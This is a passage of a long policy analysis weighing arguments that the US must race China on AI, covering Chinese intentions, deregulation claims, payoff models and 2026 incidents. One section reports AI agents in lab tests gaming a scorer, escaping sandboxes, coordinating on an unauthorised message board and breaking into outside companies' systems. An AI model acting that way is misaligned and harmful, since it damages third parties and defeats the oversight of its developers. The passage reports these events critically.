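Chinese talk about more advanced AI has grown since late 2025. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese discussion of superintelligence as evidence to the contrary. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Both remarks appear in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs, who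 has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they accept that machines may match people but don't expect the runaway advantage that makes coming first so valuable in the American account of the race.

The same month *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that an official safety framework of September 2024 had already acknowledged that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. These warnings make it hard to argue that Chinese officials see AI only as a useful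 general-purpose technology, like electricity. They do not show that China is racing, because a government with the same fear could either hurry to build such AI first or avoid building it.

CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of "super intelligence". The term is only Trump's new name for AI, so the remark is little evidence of whether China is running the same race.

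### Secrecy and the armed forces

Rendall and colleagues do not see the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release powerful open-weight models, which would be strange if they expected the technology to bring lasting dominance. But open release also helps a company that is behind, because it attracts foreign users and developers, and a company that took the lead might stop releasing its models. There is also some evidence of secrecy. Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had warned the country's AI leaders against travelling to the United States, fearing they might reveal confidential information or be held as bargaining chips.

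The military evidence is the thinnest. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence, wrote in November 2026 that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). He proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats such as cyberattacks and financial shocks, which is quite different from a weapons programme. The park that Xi visited displayed chips designed for nuclear missiles. State security minister Chen Yixin has listed the use of AI in modern warfare among six main risks to China. But in September a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to treat military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race.

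This evidence makes it very likely that China, like the United States, wants AI in its armed forces, although none of it comes from the People's Liberation Army itself. But it doesn't connect the army to an AGI project, and an army can use AI to guide missiles without seeking AGI.

### What outsiders can infer

Some 2026 assessments still describe a race. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that both sides "continue to drive a headlong race" towards potentially unfathomable capabilities. But the companies it names as starting to use their best models to train the next ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both American. Mint reports that Beijing regards AI as the main battleground of its rivalry with the United States and will not slow down. It adds that many Chinese engineers think they trail by months or more and see catastrophe as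 a remote concern. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear alone should not lead to restrictions, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. A country racing to AGI would probably refuse to slow down, but so would one that is behind and wants economic growth.

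The three sceptical accounts could all be right, but their sources overlap, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

Public documents are fairly good evidence of what Beijing wants from its officials. A programme like AI+ works only if thousands of city governments and companies know about it, so the state has to announce it and has little reason to fake it. A secret AGI project could run with far fewer people knowing about it, so its absence from AI+ is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Outsiders also cannot assume that published warnings are propaganda. An article by Chen warned that runaway AI could threaten Party control, and an unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that it accurately reflected private thinking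 in Xi's government, though this is one person's judgement.

The more likely outsiders would be to notice a secret state AGI project in China, the more reassuring it is that they have seen none. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of such a project at 20 percent. If outsiders would have had a 60 percent chance of noticing it but have noticed nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9 percent. If they would have had only a 10 percent chance, it should fall only to about 18 percent. The starting figure is invented, but the calculation shows why two people can draw different conclusions from the same lack of evidence.

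A large Chinese project would leave physical traces. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American programme monitor the electricity use of Chinese data centres, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important researchers and organisations. Such monitoring might detect a giant training centre, but it would not detect a recent decision by Xi or a plan to start once enough chips arrived. According to the paper, Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, which is a reason not to assume that every gap in the evidence hides a secret programme.

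### Whether China would race in response

Supporters of racing often say that China will race regardless of what the United States does. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes this from the claim that China would race because the United States did. American restraint might prevent the race altogether if China would race only in response, but if China would race anyway, the United States would lose ground and gain nothing.

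Evidence about present behaviour cannot settle which is true. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. China's record so far suggests that talk alone does not have this effect. Beijing has still not pooled its chips, even though American politicians have been announcing a race for years and American companies have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

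One explanation for why China has not raced to build AGI is that it has had too few chips. Another is that its leaders have not believed that getting there first would be worth much. A government that expects AGI to be distant, or any lead to be brief, may see no need to match a rival's heavy spending. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, makes a similar point on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" and thinks they could follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence.

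To join the race, China would therefore probably need to believe both that the United States was racing and that the winner would keep its lead. US officials have given it plenty of evidence for the first belief. The *Qiushi* article and the new talk of self-improving models suggest that the second may be spreading in China. If it does spread, China's restraint up to 2026 will be a poor guide to what it does next.

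## The argument that safety rules should wait until the race is won

The speed-first argument, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", is that governments should keep safety rules light, or put them off, until the American lead is secure. Its supporters reason that Chinese companies are close behind and that whichever country leads will set the terms for everyone else. This reasoning does not depend on showing that China is trying to reach AGI first.

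### The case for speed

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also argued that rules protect large companies from small ones, because small firms struggle to pay the legal costs of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and some have blocked European users instead. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should consider whom it would benefit. Near the end he said that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", "but focus matters".

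Senator Ted Cruz relies more on history. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he says that innovation will beat China, not "European-style regulations". At the hearing, recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that Congress chose light rules for the internet in the 1990s and that the United States then became a leading exporter of technology. He also said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. In the committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?*, he adds that criminal, consumer-protection and other laws already govern AI, and that Congress should base any new rules on evidence instead of fear.

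The urgency comes from people like the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In January 2026 Sacks, then at the White House, equated calls for more safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race, according to Fortune (2026). After leaving the White House, he warned against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes his estimate that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts".

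The strongest version of the combined argument is roughly as follows. The leading country in AI will greatly influence how everyone else uses it, and it is better for the United States to have that influence than for China to have it. The American lead is short, and China won't slow down because America does. Nobody yet knows which harms from AI will be serious, so rules written now will often miss them, while existing law can handle the obvious ones. Congress can add rules later, when it has better evidence, but a country that loses its lead may never get it back.

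Part of this case does not depend on a race. If light rules made the American internet industry rich, as Cruz believes, they would be good policy even if China had no AI companies, and Congress would have no reason to tighten them after the race was won. Evidence that technological leads are short is relevant only to the argument that a country should accept extra danger now in return for a lead.

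### The three premises

Abiri states the policy he is attacking in an extreme form, in which every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. Vance and Cruz do not go that far. A supporter of speed could accept some rules and still think that most of the proposed ones cost too much. But the argument needs the same three premises in either form:

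1. A lead gained by speed lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more security than haste removes.

The second premise is that rules slow developers a lot. Abiri calls it the "Low Drag Assumption", which is confusing because the name suggests that rules slow developers only a little.

Suppose a rule delays American developers by *d* months, each month of lead adds security worth *v*, and the rule prevents harm worth *h*. Under the speed-first argument, the rule is a mistake if *v* × *d* is greater than *h*. The first premise is a reason to think *v* is large, the second is that *d* is large, and the third is that *h* is small by comparison.

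Abiri holds that all three premises must be true for the argument to work, which is nearly right. If *d* is close to zero, there is almost nothing to gain by dropping the rule. But *v* could be large even for a short lead if the leader could do something decisive in that time, and Abiri grants that dropping the rule might then be rational. Whether haste makes a country less safe is a separate, large question. The first two premises are easier to check against evidence.

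### How long American leads have lasted

Abiri takes his main figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The top American model's margin over the best Chinese model there fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

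Those figures are now out of date, and they may exaggerate how much of the gap had closed. Once the leading models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores have to be close, even if their abilities differ in other ways. A margin in votes also doesn't measure how many months separate two models.

The gap still looked small in 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that it also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters eleven days after release. Both comparisons are preference tests, and skill at building web pages is weak evidence of skill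 at cyberattacks or biology. Still, the results make it hard to believe that American companies lead in every area, let alone that rivals cannot catch up.

Sacks used K3 as an argument against regulation, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." The result does support his view that China is close. But it also weakens the case for giving up safety to gain a lead, because the closer China stays, the less time America has to benefit from that lead. His claim that "every month counts" has the same problem, since a month is a larger share of a short lead, but a short lead is worth far less than a long one. One month is 17 percent of a six-month lead and just over 1 percent of a six-year lead.

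Leads are short partly because copying gets cheaper. By Abiri's figures, the cost of running a model fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Leads are also short because knowledge spreads. Developers released about two thirds of 2023's foundation models (large models on which others build products) as open source. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and hackers stole details of OpenAI's technology. Researchers carry what they know from job to job, and 47 percent of the top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates.

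Followers may still never catch up, because cheaper training helps the leader too. A company with ten times as many chips can use the same efficient methods on all of them. If a Chinese company always matches an American model six months later, America stays ahead, even though each advance is exclusive for only six months. Abiri's evidence is strong against the hope that a burst of speed will open a gap rivals cannot close, but weaker against the goal of staying six months ahead forever. Someone with that goal, though, can't also promise to add the safety rules after winning, because the race would never end.

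Sacks himself has described a market in which leads are hard to keep. In August 2025 he wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously on frontier models. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took this to mean that fears of one model dominating the rest now looked far-fetched. Sacks added that this could change. A country could also keep a lead even if none of its companies can keep one over the others, but only if something holds chips, customers or knowledge inside its borders.

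### What could make a lead last

Chips are the obvious candidate. Abiri doubts that export controls would work, and cites DeepSeek, which by his account used restricted chips and spent $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. He accepts that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. DeepSeek's success shows that a clever company can do a lot with few chips, though it would presumably have achieved more if it had not been short of them.

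Suppose, though, that the controls of November 2026 stopped all of China's remote access to chips, which the Institute for Progress estimates provides nearly a quarter of the country's computing power. If China's supply would otherwise double every year, it would need about five months to regain what it lost. The doubling rate is invented, some renting will surely continue, and a five-month hardware delay would not translate directly into a five-month delay in model quality. Still, the effect could be almost as large as the lead that Sacks thinks America has.

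A lead gained through export controls does not come from weak safety rules. Export controls are themselves a form of regulation, and if they widen the American lead, American developers have more time for testing, at least as far as competition with China is concerned.

Customers may be a better source of lasting advantage than model quality. Companies that have built their work around one supplier's AI won't switch just because a rival's model is slightly better. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate Commerce Committee in written testimony that the competition to spread technology to other countries "likely will be won by the fastest first mover". Senator Maria Cantwell feared a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, in which the United States would fall behind and then urge people to tear out a system they had already installed.

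That is a reason to sell early, but less clearly a reason to test less. Smith also said that exports depend on keeping other countries' trust, and that the countries that gained most from past technologies were often those that adopted them most widely rather than the inventors. A buyer who expects to depend on a system for ten years would probably forgive a two-week delay more readily than a serious failure.

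The best reply to Abiri on lasting leads is that AI could widen a lead by speeding up AI research. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and builds a system that triples the speed of its research. In the six months before its Chinese rival builds the same thing, the American developer does research that would have taken eighteen months at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in what the two can do has tripled. If each new system speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing. Leaks and chip shortages would limit this growth, as Arbel and Tokson expect, but we cannot tell from gaps measured in 2024 how large those effects would be.

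Testing before release would not slow this process, because a company can use a model internally during the tests. Expecting AI to take over AI research soon is therefore a weak reason to oppose such tests, but a much better reason to oppose a cap on computing power.

### How much rules slow developers

Most of the testimony that rules would be ruinous comes from companies that would have to follow them. The witnesses at Cruz's hearing came from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports Cruz's account that all four agreed a heavy-handed European approach would be "disastrous". Their agreement is weak evidence about lighter rules, because he had asked about heavy-handed ones.

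The witnesses' written requests were more mixed. CoreWeave asked the Senate Commerce Committee for "nationally consistent regulatory frameworks" so that investors could plan. Smith complained of "multi-year reviews" by federal agencies before companies can build power infrastructure, and estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over a decade. Vance likewise said in Paris that reliable power plants and chip factories would win the AI future. If the industry is waiting years for electricity, a few weeks of safety testing is unlikely to decide the race.

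Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further, concluding that rules aimed at long-term dangers, such as a hostile superintelligence, have an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Such rules might even help America a little. This conclusion would not hold for every proposal, for example one creating an agency that took a year to review each model.

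Opponents of regulation often cite Europe as a warning. Cruz attributes the entire difference in growth between the US and Europe since 1993 to technology and to shale oil and gas, but internet rules are unlikely to explain the shale portion. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues in a 2024 article that fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets have hurt Europe's technology companies more than digital regulation has. Bradford agrees that compliance can be expensive, especially for smaller firms.

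Vance has a point that regulation can favor incumbents. Abiri himself reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share, and some stopped offering mortgages. But this is a reason to write rules that spare small companies. That is fairly easy for frontier models because few companies can afford to train them.

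### China's own rules

China has placed burdens on its own AI companies, contrary to what Sacks assumed when he complained about Biden's order. In July 2023 it issued binding rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and they took effect that August. According to Abiri, companies offering such services to the public must file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Regulators had softened the draft rules by dropping a blanket requirement for licences and an unrealistic demand that content be accurate.

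The rules caused delay at first. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites, the Chinese search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed the security assessment. Reviews then seem to have sped up. Eleven companies reportedly had approval by 4 September 2023, regulators approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models cleared the process "within weeks" once regulators had standardised the paperwork. The counts are consistent with that claim but don't prove it, because they don't include how long each service waited.

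Chinese companies were working under these rules the whole time the American lead on Chatbot Arena was shrinking. The gap might have closed even faster without the rules. But a country can evidently require a review before public release and still gain on a rival that doesn't, which counts against the view that such a requirement would by itself lose the race.

Much of China's review concerns political content, so it does not show that China has already accepted the safety rules that Western critics want. Checking that a chatbot will not embarrass the Party is different from checking that it will not help someone make a weapon. Abiri uses the same rules as evidence both that Beijing loosens oversight in order to compete and that Chinese AI is no "wild west". Both can be true, because the government made the procedure easier while keeping its control over content. The lesson for the second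 premise is that review can get faster. A new process can take half a year when nobody knows how to run it, and perhaps only weeks once they do.

### Drugs, finance and cars

Abiri cites other industries as evidence that regulation need not slow innovation and sometimes speeds it up. In 1992, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration fees from drug companies and deadlines for reviewing new drugs. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of approvals rose. This is good evidence that a regulator with more money and a clear timetable can work faster.

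The improved drug review is poor evidence that drug-style approval would suit AI. Abiri's own figures support Sacks on this point, because even the improved review takes longer than the six to nine months by which Sacks thinks America leads, and it begins only after years of clinical trials. A drug company can accept the delay because its molecule will be the same when the review ends and may sell for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by then.

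Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. Abiri reports that the sandbox cut authorisation time by 40 percent, and that firms that completed testing successfully received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The second figure probably reflects the quality of the firms more than the effect of the sandbox, since investors would have preferred the successful ones anyway. Cornelli and colleagues (2024), whom Abiri also cites, found a more believable 15 percent increase in funding for participants.

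The 40 percent figure is relative to the regulator's ordinary procedure, so it shows that a good process is better than a slow one, but not that it is better than no process, which a supporter of speed would prefer. Cruz also wants a sandbox for AI, but his would let companies ask the government to waive existing rules. AI developers in the United States mostly start without any approval requirement, so a British-style sandbox would add a step for them rather than shorten one.

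Abiri's most ambitious example is California's requirement that manufacturers sell cars without exhaust emissions, which he credits with setting off the electric-car boom and producing Tesla. He also cites Cohen and Tubb (2018), a pooled analysis of earlier studies, as confirming that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. But another review he cites, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), is more cautious. It found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies.

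The cautious finding is more likely to carry over to AI. California's rule created demand for a particular product, and manufacturers had years to develop it. A requirement to test AI models might create demand for safer models or better tests, but not within the few months that matter to someone worried about China. The car evidence makes it plausible that sensible AI rules would cost little in the long run, but it doesn't show that they would make American developers faster next year.

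The evidence closest to AI is also the weakest. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58 percent. But IBM was describing its own management, and clearing data is only one step in building a model. Abiri also presents, as early data on AI regulation, a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the investors were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

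### Two weeks or six months

The second premise is true for some rules and false for others, depending mostly on how long they delay a release. Suppose an American developer is four months, or about 17 weeks, ahead of its closest Chinese rival. Two weeks of testing before release would use up about 12 percent of that lead. A six-month approval would leave the developer two months behind if the rival did not wait too. The table gives the same calculation for the two ends of Sacks's estimate.

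| Delay before release | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of testing | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Six months, as Baidu waited | 150% | 100% | 67% |
| 9.9 months, as in drug review | 248% | 165% | 110% |

These figures assume that work on the next model continues while regulators or outside experts test the current one. Every release then comes two weeks later than it otherwise would, and the lead shrinks by two weeks in total. If the developer had to stop work during each test and released four models a year, it would lose eight weeks a year, and a four-month lead would be gone in a little over two years.

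How far a safety rule sets the United States back also depends on China's own delays. If Chinese regulators spend three weeks reviewing a model before its public release, American regulators could spend three weeks reviewing a competing model without changing which reaches customers first.

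## How rapid deployment can harm every country, including the one that deploys

The last premise of the speed-first argument is that being first adds more security than haste removes. Critics answer with the shared-cost argument, which has three premises of its own:

1. Haste makes harm from AI more likely or more severe.
2. Some of the harm falls on the country that deployed the system, and some crosses its borders.
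3. The harm each country suffers, from its own systems and its rival's, exceeds what it gains by hurrying.

Most of the evidence concerns the second premise. If an American company's AI breaks into a stranger's computers, that shows harm can spread, but not whether a slower company would have avoided the accident or whether the damage outweighed the benefits of speed.

### When racing is a dilemma and when it is a mistake

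Suppose two countries must each decide whether to release an AI system early. Early release gives a country a benefit of 6, but causes harm *h* at home and harm *k* in the rival country. Each country gets 0 if neither releases early and 6 − *h* − *k* if both do. The table shows one country's payoffs when *k* is 5.

| Who releases early | Payoff if *h* = 2 | Payoff if *h* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
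| Only this country | 4 | −2 |
| Only its rival | −5 | −5 |
| Both countries | −1 | −7 |

When *h* is 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival waits, a country gets 4 by releasing and 0 by waiting. If its rival releases, it gets −1 by releasing and −5 by waiting. Both therefore release and get −1, although both would have got 0 if they had waited. When *h* is 8, releasing lowers a country's payoff by 2 whatever its rival does, so a government that understands racing is a mistake will stop without a treaty.

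In general, early release is a mistake if *h* is more than 6, and a dilemma if *h* is less than 6 but *h* + *k* is more than 6. If *h* + *k* is less than 6, both countries gain from racing, and the argument that rapid deployment harms all parties fails.

The dilemma and the mistake need different remedies. In the dilemma, a country that stops alone drops from −1 to −5, so it needs assurance that its rival will stop too, such as an agreement with a way to check compliance. Better defences would also help. If they reduced *k* from 5 to 3, both countries could release early and end up at 1.

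If racing is a mistake, the United States can fix it at home, and "China won't stop" is not a reason to continue. But a company may still profit from a release that harms its country. If it collects the whole gain of 6 and bears only 1 of the 8 in harm, it is 5 better off while its country is 2 worse off. Safety rules or legal liability can correct that incentive without China's cooperation.

Two inventions of the American engineer Thomas Midgley Jr. illustrate the difference between local and global harm. As Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* recounts, his petrol additive caused lead poisoning, and his refrigerant, Freon, released chlorofluorocarbons, which depleted the ozone layer. Lead from exhaust mostly poisoned people near the road, so a country could help itself by banning it. The ozone layer protects everyone, and governments phased out the chemicals that damaged it through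 a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

Nobody knows whether *h* is closer to 2 or to 8 for a given AI system, which is a good reason to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States give priority to both.

The example assumes that a country gains 6 even if its rival releases at the same moment. If the 6 is a prize for being first, the two countries would share it. With *h* at 2 and a gain of 3 each, both would finish at −4, which is still slightly better than the −5 a country gets by letting its rival release alone. If competition eliminated the prize, releasing alongside the rival would leave a country at −7, so it would do better to wait. A dilemma therefore requires that a country still gain something when both release.

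### How the harm arises

Some harm comes from accidents, in which an AI system does something its developer never intended. These could include military accidents and, in the extreme case, loss of control over a superintelligence. Other harm comes from misuse. Once a company releases a capable model, criminals and foreign governments can use it against anyone, including people in the country that built it.

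A technology can also harm the country that leads in it while working as its makers intended. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, makes this point with social media. He says the United States beat China to social media and asks whether that made it stronger or weaker. Abiri describes one way social media could have weakened the country. YouTube's designers built its recommendation system to maximise expected viewing time, so it can favour whatever holds people's attention, whether or not it is true.

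Harris's question is a good response to the idea that a country benefits from a technology simply by leading in it, but it is less useful as an argument against haste. Much of the harm he means comes from a business model that sells people's attention, and a platform launched two years later with the same model would probably have done much the same harm. His argument also depends on how one weighs the effects. Someone who thinks that American wealth and cultural influence outweigh the damage can answer "stronger" without an obvious mistake.

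Some releases are irreversible, which makes every other kind of harm worse. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor it, update it or withdraw it. As Abiri points out, once the company publishes the parameters, anyone can copy and modify them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Habits can be just as hard to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

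Waiting for better evidence before writing rules, as Senator Cruz wants Congress to do, is sensible when a government can correct a mistake after seeing it. If the mistake is irreversible, the evidence will arrive too late to be of much use.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were working as agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

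The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They spent most of their remaining effort trying to make the automated scorer accept those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

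The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

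The attack took place during a safety test, not after a rushed release, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A law requiring several weeks of testing before release would not have prevented the attack, and might have led to more tests of the same kind. Stricter containment and monitoring inside the company would have been more useful. OpenAI later found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

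It is less clear whether race pressure was a cause. OpenAI blames four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The company also admits that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. It does not mention competition, but it would have little reason to do so when explaining its own failure.

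There is some circumstantial evidence that OpenAI cut corners to stay ahead. It already monitored much of its other work for this sort of behaviour but had left these tests out. In July it said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so precautions do slow it down. But OpenAI may also have left out the monitoring because it hadn't foreseen the danger. An internal record of someone skipping the monitoring to save time would be much stronger evidence, though even then the rival they had in mind might have been Anthropic rather than China.

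Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These incidents also arose in testing, for which Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards. A third-party test environment that should have kept the models offline was misconfigured (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

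eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models themselves, citing their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Neither explanation includes race pressure. The article also describes a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and found no resulting harm outside the test.

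These incidents clearly show that one company's mistakes can harm another, but they are weaker evidence of harm between countries. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a test, and they would have had the same reason to attack a server abroad that held it. An American model misbehaving in a British test also shows that a government can face risks from a system it did not build.

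The developers also lost time. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. A developer that saves a few days by neglecting containment and then loses several weeks to an emergency is slower overall. To that extent, better containment is in each company's own interest, and the US government could require it without asking China for anything in return.

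But the known damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Even several incidents of this size would not outweigh a valuable national lead, so the argument that rapid deployment leaves the deploying country worse off depends on the possibility of much worse incidents.

### Disinformation, cyberattack and biological misuse

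Abiri argues that deregulation harms national security almost immediately through disinformation and cyberattacks, and within one to three years through biological misuse. He takes this timetable from testimony that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to the US Senate in July 2023.

Most of Abiri's near-term case concerns disinformation. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down, and in 2024 a fake video of President Biden was viewed 28 million times without a warning label. Abiri wants rules that require media files to carry records of where they came from, require platforms to disclose how they choose what to promote, and make platforms legally liable for ignoring foreseeable harm. He says that removing such rules "simply subsidizes adversaries".

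The examples show that fakes can spread quickly, but view counts don't measure how many people believed the video, let alone whether it changed their votes. The proposed remedies also work better on law-abiding companies than on hostile governments. Abiri cites detection rates above 95 percent, but that figure comes from OpenAI's tool for recognising images from its own DALL·E model. A foreign intelligence service can choose a generator whose images the tool doesn't recognise.

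Labels and disclosure rules would hardly slow the development of frontier models, so a government could impose them and keep racing. That makes them hard to oppose on the grounds that they would help China win. But it also makes disinformation a poor argument against racing, though it remains an argument for regulating platforms.

The 2026 evidence supports Abiri much better on cyberattacks, which he covers more briefly. He warned that cheap models could give ransomware gangs capabilities that only elite intelligence services used to have. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents found previously unknown security flaws and used them against a real company without a human directing them. A small gang could not have done this in July, because OpenAI let some of the agents use far more computation than its customers can buy. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach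 comparable capabilities soon. If they do, Abiri's warning could come true even if OpenAI keeps its own models under control.

His main remedies, labels on videos and disclosure rules for platforms, would not have stopped the agents. Open models, which he regards as a structural vulnerability, helped in the defence. OpenAI says Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with its own open-source models before the two companies were in contact. A rule that kept capable open models from the public would also keep them from defenders.

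Abiri writes in his abstract that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands", a much stronger claim than those in his sources. Amodei predicted that within two to three years AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a sophisticated biological attack. Abiri also cites a RAND report, which says that language models can help people without expertise by providing protocols and troubleshooting. He adds that AI is wearing down the older barriers of practical skill, specialised equipment and institutional control.

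Amodei's forecast covered the period up to July 2026. It was about what people would be able to do, so an absence of known attacks would not refute it. The best test would be a controlled trial of whether untrained people get further in a laboratory with an AI model's help than without it. Abiri instead relies on forecasts and expert assessments, which are enough to justify precautions but not the confident claim in his abstract.

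If the danger is real, the situation is close to the dilemma in the worked example. Diseases and published model parameters can both cross any border. If the United States limited open-weight releases, Americans would still be exposed to similar Chinese models as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them. American restraint would remove one source of danger, but an agreement between the two countries would help far more.

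### Waiting to find out

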